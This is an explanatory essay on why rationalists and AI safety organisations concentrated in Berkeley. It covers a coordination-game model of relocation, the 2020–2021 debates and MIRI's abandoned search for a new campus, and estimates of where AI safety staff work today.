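A city is worth something to a resident on its own merits, and worth more if friends and possible employers are there too. Let *m* be the city's own merits, *n* the number of community members living there, and *b* the value that each of them adds. The city's value to one person is then:

*V* = *m* + *bn*

Suppose 400 rationalists live in Berkeley, and the city itself, apart from the community, is worth 20 points to each of them. City B is cheaper and safer, so it is worth 50. Each community member in a city adds a quarter of a point for everyone in the community there, and moving subtracts 10 points. With everyone in Berkeley, each person has 20 + 100 = 120 points. If they all moved to City B, each would have 50 + 100 − 10 = 140, but someone who moved alone would have only about 40.

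| People already in City B | Value of staying in Berkeley | Value of moving next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 40.25 |
| 100 | 95 | 65.25 |
| 160 | 80 | 80.25 |
| 300 | 45 | 115.25 |
| 399 | 20.25 | 140 |

Nobody gains by moving until 160 others have moved. After that, each departure makes Berkeley worse for those who remain, and they have good reason to follow quickly.

Economists have studied the same problem in technical standards, which are also worth more to each user when others adopt them. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that this can trap an industry in an inferior standard if firms have incomplete information, but not if they all want the same thing and have complete information. In the example, the first person could safely leave Berkeley if they were certain that the other 399 felt the same way and would follow. *Installed Base and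 Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) adds that when a change has to be gradual, the people who switch early bear more than their share of the burden.

Even a move across the bay can stall in this way. Austin, who works at the charitable funding platform Manifund, wondered why the AI safety workspaces were all in Berkeley when so much important work on AI happened in San Francisco. He recounts in *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF* that he asked a major funder and the leaders of several Berkeley workspaces about this. They all agreed that San Francisco should have a workspace and hoped somebody else would start it. Austin eventually started one himself, called Mox, which opened with more than 40 members.

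The example has two stable outcomes, with everyone in Berkeley or everyone in City B. *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman 1989) uses a trade model to study when the past determines which outcome occurs and when people's expectations of one another do. The rationalists were already in Berkeley, so a mass move would have required many of them to expect the others to go.

They also had to agree on a destination. If half of the 400 went to City B and half to an equally good City C, each person would have 50 + 50 − 10 = 90 points, 30 fewer than in Berkeley. Even if everyone in a community would like to leave, they can therefore still be better off staying.

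### What the pandemic changed

The MIRI employee reopened the question in 2020 because the pandemic had removed many of the reasons to stay. People could work and study from anywhere, many could end their leases, and they could not see their friends anyway. In the example, if lockdown cuts the value of each fellow resident from 0.25 to 0.05 points, staying in Berkeley is worth 40 points and leaving alone is worth 40.05, so even the first person has a slight reason to go.

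However, people who leave for this reason need not choose the same place. As the group houses closed, their residents scattered around the world. According to the essay, most of those who remained were there because of their friends, and it expressed hope that the others would come back. When people could meet again, living near friends would regain its value, and Berkeley was still the obvious place to find them.

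People complained about rent, wildfires, power cuts, taxes, homelessness and crime in the Bay Area. The essay also listed schools as a consideration, though its author was not sure good ones existed anywhere. But one North Oakland resident loved the parks, found the weather wonderful for about ten months of the year, and had paid more than $1,000 a month in rent in only one of the past six years.

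Readers proposed alternatives, and other readers found fault with most of them.

| Place | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Moraga, a suburb near Berkeley | Quieter and more scenic | As expensive as Berkeley, with small houses far apart and no pavements |
| Seattle | Rents 20 per cent below Berkeley's, no state income tax, many jobs for programmers | Worse wildfires, less dynamic than the Bay Area |
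| Reno, Nevada | A room for $400 a month, no state income tax | About eight hours from the Bay Area by bus, two wildfire warnings that year |
| New Hampshire | Cheap housing, less than an hour from Boston | The few rationalists already there seemed isolated |
| Rural Wyoming | 2,200 acres for $1 million | More than three and a half hours' drive from Denver |
| Berlin | Easy to live in without German, good for walking | Software engineers might earn 70 per cent less |

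The essay also noted that many American towns forbid unrelated adults from sharing a home, so moving to a cheaper town might have meant giving up the group houses rationalists lived in.

One commenter thought that rationalists would certainly be happier elsewhere, but that the Bay Area was better for their work. A top programmer would be easier to lure there than to Montevideo or Blackpool, and an occasional reader of LessWrong was more likely to live there already. The commenter suggested that those who still wanted to leave copy the Free State Project, in which 20,000 libertarians agreed to move to one state once enough people had signed up. They voted for New Hampshire. This kind of agreement, called an assurance contract, protects the first people to sign from having to move alone.

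The commenter guessed that 50 signatures might be enough for the rationalists. In the example, 50 people who moved together would have 50 + 12.5 − 10 = 52.5 points each, far below the 120 they started with. They could be sure of gaining only if more than 320 people signed the contract. But real people care much more about a few close friends and colleagues than about 400 acquaintances, so 50 might be enough if they took most of their friends with them. The commenter was probably too attached to a group house to join.

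Another participant thought coordination was basically impossible because people needed different things, and had more hope for moves that would make sense even if nobody followed. For example, someone could buy a house in a small town within commuting distance, and others could later buy houses nearby. This avoids the first mover's problem, but limits the choice to places that someone would enjoy without the community.

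### The spreadsheet

Six weeks after her essay, the MIRI employee published *Location Discussion Takeaways* with a spreadsheet comparing the proposed cities. Many of its nearly 1,500 cells were still empty because she had worked on it alone, so she asked readers to fill in a column or two. People outside MIRI had shown the most interest in college towns such as Austin and Ann Arbor, and in European cities such as Berlin, Prague and London.

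More data could not have settled the question. Some people wanted a low cost of living and others wanted high salaries, which are seldom found in the same place, and some preferred the risk of wildfires to cold winters. Farrell and Saloner's 1985 paper also considers how far communication can free an industry from an inferior standard. The rationalists discussed the question at length and found that their preferences differed.

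The author ranked a thriving community and a sense of safety above personal taste. She used safety to mean freedom from crime, political violence, social pressure and money worries. Some rationalists wanted to leave the cities, or the United States, because they feared unrest. She thought unrest was very unlikely to affect them and did not see why the countryside would be safer, since rural areas are often politically polarised and have many guns.

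She recommended that both the community and MIRI stay in the Bay Area. If California became unbearable, for example because the wildfire season kept getting longer, she would choose Boston, or Oxford if they had to leave the country. She suspected that she disliked the Bay Area more than its average rationalist did, and would probably have moved everyone to Oxford if she could have done it by magic. Her advice to stay despite this preference illustrates the coordination problem.

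### MIRI's search for a new home

MIRI was the organisation most likely to break the deadlock. By the end of 2020 its staff had been considering a move for several years, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). They were worried about the housing crisis and other failures of government, disliked some of the local culture, and feared that things might suddenly get much worse.

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, MIRI moved much of its work from Berkeley to rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine. They found surprisingly large benefits in having quiet surroundings and colleagues close by, and felt that they tested important ideas sooner and changed direction faster. MIRI acknowledged that much of the energy of retreats comes from their being new and short, but suspected that this didn't fully explain the benefits. This was hardly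 a fair comparison with Berkeley in normal times, though, because the office there was unavailable for much of that year.

In September 2020 another MIRI employee wrote that the institute was very seriously considering a move and that, if it left the country, it would most likely go to Canada. The main options were the Toronto area and the north-eastern United States, including New Hampshire. The employee advised people not to choose where to live on the assumption that MIRI would stay. This weakened people's expectation that everyone would return to Berkeley but did not give them another place to go.

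*Location Discussion Takeaways*, written by a MIRI employee, argues that MIRI was paying too little attention to whether anyone could follow if it moved. She and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could name only five who might move to rural New Hampshire for MIRI. Toronto had more jobs, but Americans would need visas. Moving MIRI alone would also be awkward because it shared Anna Salamon with CFAR, which handled much of the LessWrong team's administration.

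By May 2021 MIRI had spent hundreds of hours on the search and narrowed a long list to about 30 promising places. *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* announced that MIRI was moving "with high probability" and asked readers for advice. MIRI wanted a campus, or at least the beginnings of one, on 20 acres or preferably more than 50, with permission to build.

MIRI's most important criterion for a new location was whether researchers could think well there. They needed peaceful walks, and neighbours who would not consider it silly or crazy to try to save the world. The staff also had to like living there, which meant affordable housing, low crime, tolerance of gay and transgender people, and a government unlikely to turn against technologists. Partners had to be able to find jobs, and friends and potential recruits had to be able to visit easily. MIRI favoured places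 outside a city but close enough for restaurant deliveries and Uber, and very few had a suitable property for sale. It had heard good things about Madison, Wisconsin, but found nothing there.

MIRI had found possible campuses in two places, Bellingham and Peekskill. Bellingham, a city of 90,000 in Washington State, is between Seattle and Vancouver. The property there was in a quiet forest full of trails, and homes in the city cost about 40 per cent as much per square foot as in Berkeley. Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, is 65 to 75 minutes from New York City by train. MIRI imagined a chain of rationalist communities along the railway, from the very rural to the very urban. It was also interested in Austin, Reno and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, but had not found a suitable campus in any of them. The post gave even odds that MIRI would abandon the campus idea and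 rent ordinary offices in a city like Reno.

In the comments, someone from Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest donor in 2020, said in a personal capacity that both finalists were too far from major cities and would make it harder to hire good people. The distance would be hardest on recruits with working partners, since both people would need jobs. The area around Peekskill also has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, and the post included about a dozen questions about ticks.

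On 28 June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the process, announced that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to move emerged. The main reason was that MIRI was uncertain about its own plans and did not want to take on the large cost of moving based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It planned to let more staff work from elsewhere over the next 12 months. Bellingham had also come to seem too isolated and too dark in winter, and MIRI was still investigating Lyme disease when it ended the search.

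In his announcement, Borgeson gave strategy as the main reason MIRI stayed in Berkeley. MIRI's experiment with rural working groups had made the countryside attractive, but MIRI also credited the groups with helping researchers change course faster. The biggest change was to abandon its main research programme, which left MIRI unsure what it would do next and therefore unwilling to buy a campus. Some people later assumed that MIRI had stayed because it could not give up the established community. This may have played a part, since Borgeson said that readers' comments had been important and mentioned isolation as a drawback of Bellingham. MIRI was still based in Berkeley in 2026.

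### Whether the community needed Berkeley

Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, suspected that the rationalist community as a whole basically wouldn't exist without its centre in Berkeley. He thought it very unlikely that he would have started the project to revive LessWrong if he had not known another rationalist, Vaniver, socially. He had moved to the area because MIRI and CFAR were there.

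Vaniver gives Berkeley less credit for the revival of LessWrong. Vaniver recalls laying the groundwork while living in Austin and keeping up with other rationalists by flying to CFAR reunions and Solstice gatherings. Habryka seems to have committed to the project at a New Year's party, a few months after Vaniver moved to the Bay Area. Being in the same city made it easier to meet the other people whose support they needed, but Vaniver was not sure that video calls would have failed.

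Vaniver also doubted that one large community had achieved much more than several smaller ones would have. If MIRI had always been in Oxford, there would probably still have been groups in the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Seattle, and each might have been healthier without losing members to Berkeley. People might still have changed employers, but that would have meant changing cities too. *Location Discussion Takeaways* expresses a similar doubt about Habryka's claim, although it bases its advice to stay partly on that claim.

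Berkeley helped one commenter on *One hub or many*, an October 2020 discussion, to take part in the community and discouraged another. The first had been too shy to contact rationalists online after the ones they knew moved to the Bay Area. They later moved in with the LessWrong team, and cried for an hour before publishing their first post while someone sat beside them for encouragement. The second had stayed away for years, partly because the community's blogs were full of obscure references to personal dramas in Berkeley. At a meetup near home, they found people friendlier and more ordinary than they had expected, and by the time of the discussion they ran a group themselves.

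Habryka's claim is too strong if it covers everyone who calls themselves a rationalist. Readers had gathered on the blogs and started meeting in New York before the Singularity Institute moved to Berkeley. The claim is more plausible for the organisations. Another participant in *One hub or many* argued that jobs connected with the community set the Bay Area apart, since many cities had meetups. The people most willing to organise a local group often wanted such a job, so a smaller city would have needed employers as well as enthusiasts to keep these organisers.

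### The case for the East Coast

The location debate resumed in March 2022 with *Where would we set up the next EA hubs*. It argued that the many effective altruists then living temporarily in the Bahamas showed how willing people were to move for a good enough reason, though it did not recommend the islands for the long term. A temporary stay is weak evidence that people would move permanently, because a visitor can keep a home and friends elsewhere.

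Later that year an effective altruist argued that the American movement should centre on the East Coast, between Boston and Washington. The region has far more top universities to recruit from than the Bay Area. People working on pandemics would be near the experts in Boston and Baltimore, and those working on policy would be near the federal government. Flights to London are also about three hours shorter from New York than from San Francisco. Under the proposal, AI safety work would stay in the Bay Area, near the leading companies.

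Critics replied that the proposal compared one metropolitan area with several. One critic thought people in a hub should be able to meet every week, and Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for that. New organisations would also lose the advantage of being near the movement's funders. The same critic, who lived in the Boston area, enjoyed its more relaxed social life but expected this to disappear if the city became as important as Berkeley. The proposal gave people whose main concern was AI little reason to move, since it conceded that their work should stay where it was.

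In December 2025, a Boston organiser argued more modestly in *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* that although Berkeley has more rationalists than anywhere else, other cities have enough. While trying to schedule a board game night in Boston, the organiser found that almost every evening that week already had a related event. New York had forecasting jobs and Boston had AI jobs. A reader added that rationalists in Maryland willing to commute to Washington could "help run the world".

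The reader who was thriving after moving from New York to Berkeley said the choice depends on how much company a person wants. Someone content with a weekly meetup and a couple of festivals a year has many options besides the Bay Area. In the earlier example, suppose this person gets no further benefit once 60 rationalists live in the same city. Berkeley is worth 20 + 15 = 35 points to them, and a rival city that already has 60 rationalists is worth 50 + 15 − 10 = 55. They can leave without waiting for anyone else, but people who want more company have good reason to stay.

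Professional workspaces are harder to start because somebody has to sign a lease before the members arrive. Topaz and Covarrubias had found a building in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a shared AI safety office when they published *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?* (2025). Before deciding whether to rent it, they asked people to say publicly whether they would work there.

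## How the concentration shaped where AI safety work is done

In the summer of 2013, MIRI and CFAR shared one floor of a building on Addison Street in Berkeley. By 2025 the city had at least six organisations with ten or more people working on AI safety, and San Francisco had several more. Some of the newer organisations came because the rationalists were already there, but others came for a donor, a university or the AI companies and might have come without them.

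### GiveWell and 80,000 Hours

GiveWell had five full-time employees and one part-time employee when it finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. GiveWell (2013) gave no reason for the move but mentioned that it was sharing an office with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple meant to give away most of their wealth (Karnofsky 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*). In 2012 Good Ventures gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities and another $1.1 million in grants that GiveWell had helped choose.

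This partnership became important to AI safety through GiveWell Labs, a small project that looked for promising causes outside GiveWell's usual field of global health. Labs later became Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which grew into the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. GiveWell had moved in with a donor, much as the Singularity Institute had moved in 2005 to be near its donors. The group houses across the bay probably had little to do with GiveWell's move.

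80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers, gave different reasons for coming to the Bay Area, including the presence of like-minded people. It first came from June to September 2015 to take part in Y Combinator, a training programme for start-ups. The trip was the main reason its yearly costs rose by 60 per cent, to £181,630, but it decided to return for good. It expected the talent pool and its contacts in the tech industry to help it grow, and wrote that the Bay Area had become "the most active hub for effective altruism" (80,000 Hours, 2016).

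The trustees of 80,000 Hours had approved its move to the Bay Area by May 2016, but some of the staff were still waiting for visas the following spring, according to the Alignment Forum. In December 2018 it listed relocating to London among its priorities for the next year, without explaining why, and it left in 2019. By then it was helping people find jobs at Open Philanthropy in San Francisco, DeepMind in London and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, so it had useful contacts in both the Bay Area and England.

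Another group, the Effective Altruism Foundation, went to London in the same year. It studied how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, including suffering caused by conflicts between advanced AI systems. It hoped to attract and keep staff more easily in London and to work with researchers there and in Oxford. It had some basis for comparison, having just held workshops in Berlin, in the Bay Area and near London. 80,000 Hours had given much the same reasons for going to California three years earlier, but by 2019 the Bay Area was no longer the only place that offered these advantages.

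### The university and the shared offices

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, three years after MIRI took its office two blocks from the campus. CHAI's founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had been teaching at Berkeley since the 1980s, so his presence there was not a result of MIRI's move or the wider rationalist migration.

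Rationalists supplied some of the AI safety staff. In 2017 CFAR wrote profiles of 22 alumni whose work it considered especially valuable, including people at CHAI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and DeepMind's safety team, as well as people reviving LessWrong.

The revival of LessWrong led to an office in downtown Berkeley for people working on AI alignment. Oliver Habryka's team, which became Lightcone Infrastructure, opened it in addition to running the website. In the summer of 2022, about 40 people used the office each week, and about 140 had access.

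The other large shared office downtown, Constellation, mostly housed organisations. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit of about 30 people, ran it and shared it with staff from Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several others. People who worked there could talk to funders, possible employers and rival research teams over lunch.

Both offices were selective, and people they rejected did not always know why. Members could bring guests, so the easiest way in was to know a member, as it had been with the group houses. A commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, which argued in 2022 for centring the American movement on the East Coast, wrote that access to the top workspaces marked out the Bay Area's elite.

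Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, the conference campus. Among other things, the campus hosts MATS, a programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Programmes like this now do what the house on Benton Street did, bringing in promising strangers for a season and letting them meet people they might work with. They can attract people partly because others are going. According to the same comment on the East Coast proposal, many student organisers spent the summer of 2022 in Berkeley because they knew that other organisers would be there.

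### Why a field gathers in one place

AI safety in Berkeley has had all the advantages that the English economist Alfred Marshall described in 1890, when he explained why an industry often settles in one town and stays there. Workers with unusual skills go where many employers want them, and employers go where the workers are. Suppliers can specialise because they have enough customers nearby, and ideas spread faster among people who see each other often. Some of these advantages are easier to demonstrate in Berkeley than others.

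The advantage to workers grows quickly with the number of employers. If each employer in a city has a 5 per cent chance of offering a suitable job in a given month, a job seeker has a 5 per cent chance of finding one with a single employer, 40 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with twenty. More employers should also make it less dangerous to fall out with any one of them. But the calculation assumes that openings are independent, and many AI safety organisations have depended on the same funder, so they may all stop hiring at once if it cuts back.

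In July 2016, before it moved back, 80,000 Hours hired Jesse Avshalomov, who had led a team of about 20 at a Bay Area start-up worth $1 billion. Some CFAR alumni found jobs through people they met at its workshops.

Experienced researchers are the scarcest workers in AI safety. At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior people to supervise beginners was limiting the field's growth. This shortage gives beginners a strong reason to move to the few cities where senior researchers work. A new city would find it hard to catch up, since it would need to attract senior researchers before it could train many junior ones.

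Shared services include offices, where small groups get meals, meeting rooms and company that none of them could provide alone. In Oxford, too, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and two other organisations planned to move into one building in 2020, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review Appendix* (2020).

Some shared services don't require people to live close together. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that gave money to REACH, manages research expenses for 26 groups, and could do this almost as easily for a group in Ohio as for one in Berkeley. It also helps Coefficient Giving administer grants. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) mentions the charity as an example of how hard it is to separate AI safety spending from other spending.

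The concentration's effect on ideas is the hardest to trace. A reader quoted on the Alignment Forum thought that in-person discussion, for instance at CFAR workshops, had "far outstripped" what people were publishing on blogs. By that account, anyone who learned about the field only from LessWrong would have been out of date.

A single large group also allows more pairs of people to meet than two smaller ones. The 140 people with access to Lightcone's office could form 9,730 different pairs. If half of them had worked in another city, the two offices together would have allowed only 4,830. Most pairs never produce anything, but nobody knows in advance which ones will. Habryka, for example, credits the revival of LessWrong to his acquaintance with Vaniver.

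*There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that too much concentration leads to groupthink, and that the British and Bay Area groups do better work because they have different priorities and argue about them. It also points out that people with established lives elsewhere often can't move, however convinced they are. In 2009, a programmer with a mortgage had to turn down Salamon's call for visiting fellows for the same reason.

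The essay recommends opening shared offices in more cities, but concedes that it is hard to justify an office without people to use it, and hard to attract people without an office. A Swiss organisation found that its summer fellowship did not solve this problem, because fellows usually went home at the end of the season and no local community built up. It moved the fellowship to a shared office in London because Switzerland had so few people working on catastrophic risks.

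### What happened to CFAR's alumni

If being near others in the field is so useful, people who moved to the Bay Area should have achieved more than those who did not. CFAR came closest to testing this in the 2016 and 2017 alumni surveys used in its impact report.

By June 2017 CFAR had 894 alumni. Its staff read alumni responses and looked for people whose "expected impact" on the world had increased. A person counted if their new path looked valuable and was substantially better than their old one, and if CFAR had played a significant part in the change. The staff found 159 such people, about 18 per cent of alumni.

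People could be counted among the 159 without having worked in AI safety. The 159 included 28 people who had taken concrete steps towards technical AI safety work but did not yet have a job or a record in the field. Another 32 qualified through donations, for which CFAR required at least $5,000 or a plan to give 5 per cent of income. Fifteen had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it.

The report found that 29% of the alumni who had increased their expected impact by CFAR's standard had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other respondents. It doesn't give the number of people who moved, but this can be estimated. Roughly half the alumni replied. If exactly half did, and all 159 in the first group were among them, there were 447 respondents, 288 of them in the second group. About 46 people in the first group and 20 in the second would then have moved.

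| Estimated from CFAR's percentages | Increased expected impact | Did not, or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved because of CFAR | 46 | 20 | 66 |
| Did not | 113 | 268 | 381 |
| Total | 159 | 288 | 447 |

On these estimates, 70 per cent of the people who moved because of CFAR had increased their expected impact, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The 66 movers would equal about a sixth of the 400 or more rationalists whom *Location Discussion Takeaways* counted in the Bay Area before the pandemic. CFAR may therefore have been one of the community's main sources of new residents, although some of the movers may have joined other circles or left by then.

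The gap between movers and others is large, but several things probably exaggerate it. About a quarter of the respondents, or about 112 people, went into the lower group only because they had written too little for CFAR's staff to judge. If they also skipped the question about moving, the true figure for the rest of the lower group would be about 11 per cent instead of 7. The half who did not reply are a greater worry, since people who got little out of a workshop have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

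CFAR's staff also did the judging, and they had an interest in finding success. They added a few people to the 159 after talking to them, which is easier to do with someone who lives nearby. They also counted working for MIRI or CFAR as impact. Those jobs were in Berkeley, so some alumni may have moved because they took the job that qualified them.

CFAR acknowledged that enthusiasm might explain the link with moving, and its other results support this. Volunteering for CFAR or attending an alumni workshop predicted increased impact about as well as moving did. Of the 159, 35 per cent had done one or the other since April 2015, compared with 7 per cent of the other respondents. A weekend of volunteering is unlikely to help a career as much as moving to another city, so both are probably signs of enthusiasm.

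The profiles of the 22 alumni also support this. Twelve of them worked on AI safety or seemed likely to, and those doing direct work had all heard of the subject before they attended CFAR. For eight people it was already a major focus. The Bay Area may have helped them find colleagues and jobs, but they did not get the idea of working on AI safety there.

### Where the staff are now

The field has grown a great deal since CFAR's study. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The analysis doesn't sort organisations by city, but assigning the larger ones to their main offices shows roughly where people work.

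The table below includes organisations with an estimated staff of ten or more in the category shown. It leaves out those that work mostly remotely.

| Place | Technical research | Policy and other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | METR 31, MATS 20, Constellation 18, FAR 15, CHAI 10, Redwood Research 10 | None | 104 |
| San Francisco | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, OpenAI 15, Transluce 15 | AI Objectives Institute 16, Open Philanthropy 15, OpenAI 10 | 140 |
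| London and Oxford | AI Security Institute 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19, Conjecture 10, LISA 10 | Centre for the Governance of AI 40, AI Security Institute 25, Ada Lovelace Institute 15, Google DeepMind 10, ControlAI 10 | 219 |

Berkeley and San Francisco have 244 people working on AI safety, only slightly more than the 219 in London and Oxford. The Bay Area has many more people in technical research (203 to 119) but far fewer in policy (41 to 100). The British total includes 75 staff at the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test advanced AI systems.

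Including more small organisations would probably widen the Bay Area's lead, because Berkeley has many of them. One is MIRI, which brought the field to Berkeley but now accounts for very little of it. MIRI stopped its technical research in 2024, and the analysis counts five people there, all in advocacy.

These numbers are approximate. The analyst found the organisations with an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A commenter from CHAI put its technical staff at about 18, not 10. Another, from a Cambridge institute, thought perhaps a quarter of its listed staff worked on the risks in question. The table also lists all of Google DeepMind's safety staff under London, although some work in California.

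More recent figures have the same problems. In the spring of 2026 a contractor for MATS tried to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes some of the difficulties. One funder had senior or advisory roles at four organisations and could easily be counted four times, while contractors might not be counted at all. Many groups work only partly on AI. The project ended just before a large increase in funding, so even an accurate count would soon have been too low.

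A 2020 survey of effective altruists had already shown a similar balance between the two countries. Of 1,163 respondents, 100 lived in the Bay Area, about 80 in London and about 50 in Oxford, according to *Say nay to the Bay as the default*. The Bay Area had more respondents than any other place, but fewer than London and Oxford combined, which are about an hour apart by train. The survey covered people interested in any cause, not only AI.

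*There should be more AI safety hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as where most AI safety talent is, followed by Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. Oxford's position is weaker than this list suggests, because none of the larger technical organisations in the table is there and FHI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in the city in 2005, closed in 2024.

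### Would the field have come to the Bay Area anyway?

The locations of AI companies can explain much of where AI safety work is done, without reference to the rationalist community. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is in London. People who want to make these companies' systems safer have good reason to live near them or work for them. Andy Jones, who was recruiting for Anthropic, thought it was no accident that effective altruists gathered in much the same cities as other ambitious young graduates, who will pay absurd living costs to be there.

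The AI Security Institute's decision to open a San Francisco office in 2024 supports this view, because the institute is part of the British government and did not grow out of Berkeley's group houses. In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, the institute said it wanted to hire more people, work closely with its American counterpart and see more of the wider research community.

The number of AI companies in a city is a poor guide to how much safety work is done there. PitchBook, which tracks private companies, has ranked the 500 most valuable AI companies, and Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* sorts them by city.

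| City | Companies in the top 500 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 70 |
| New York | 44 |
| Beijing | 23 |
| Palo Alto | 21 |
| London | 19 |
| Boston | 16 |
| Mountain View | 11 |

New York has more than twice as many of these companies as London but far fewer people working on AI safety. *There should be more AI safety hubs* lists Seattle, Los Angeles and Austin among the cities that have plenty of programmers but no centre for AI safety. London and San Francisco each have a company at the frontier of AI development, which most cities on the list lack.

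Excluding the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, Berkeley has 104 technical staff at the larger organisations and San Francisco has 44. The industry's location does not easily explain this, because Berkeley is not among the ten cities with the most companies. If safety organisations had simply followed the industry, they would have settled in San Francisco, Palo Alto or Mountain View.

The university explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Of the people in the table, only CHAI's ten belong to it. Stanford also has a centre for AI safety, with an estimated 20 staff, and is closer to many of the companies, but no comparable group of independent nonprofits has formed around it. Nationally, too, the best universities for AI are not where most of the jobs are. *AI Hubs in the United States*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, places 53 per cent of the top programmes in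 the eastern half of the country and 27 per cent in the western half, but 41 per cent of AI employment on the West Coast and 23 per cent on the East Coast.

Funders better explain why AI safety nonprofits are in the Bay Area than why they are in Berkeley. GiveWell and Good Ventures were in San Francisco, as Open Philanthropy was after them, so a nonprofit that only wanted to be near its donors could have set up there.

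The rationalists had been in Berkeley since 2010, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so they are the most likely reason that safety organisations chose Berkeley, across the bay from both companies. The group houses can't have been the main attraction for most of these organisations, because five of the six larger ones in Berkeley date from 2021 or later, after the pandemic had closed most of the houses. By then the city had experienced researchers, other nonprofits and soon two large shared offices, and a new organisation could have chosen Berkeley for these without knowing or caring about their history.

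In Oxford, a few early arrivals created a hub without a local AI industry. Effective altruists gathered there because the philosophers who developed the movement's ideas already worked at the university. FHI started in the same year that Yudkowsky moved to Silicon Valley, and the Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of it. But when the university closed FHI, Oxford had no large AI company to keep technical researchers there. Berkeley lost MIRI's technical programme in the same year but still had more than a hundred people in the field.

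In London, by contrast, companies and a government created a hub without a wave of bloggers moving in first. London is not a completely separate case, since some of its people came from Oxford and CFAR's alumni included staff at DeepMind, but it is the best indication of how the Bay Area might have looked if the rationalists had never come. San Francisco would probably have safety teams at its AI companies, some start-ups and a few nonprofits, and CHAI would probably be in Berkeley. The 94 people at Berkeley's other five large organisations might have worked in San Francisco or London instead, and some of them might never have entered the field.
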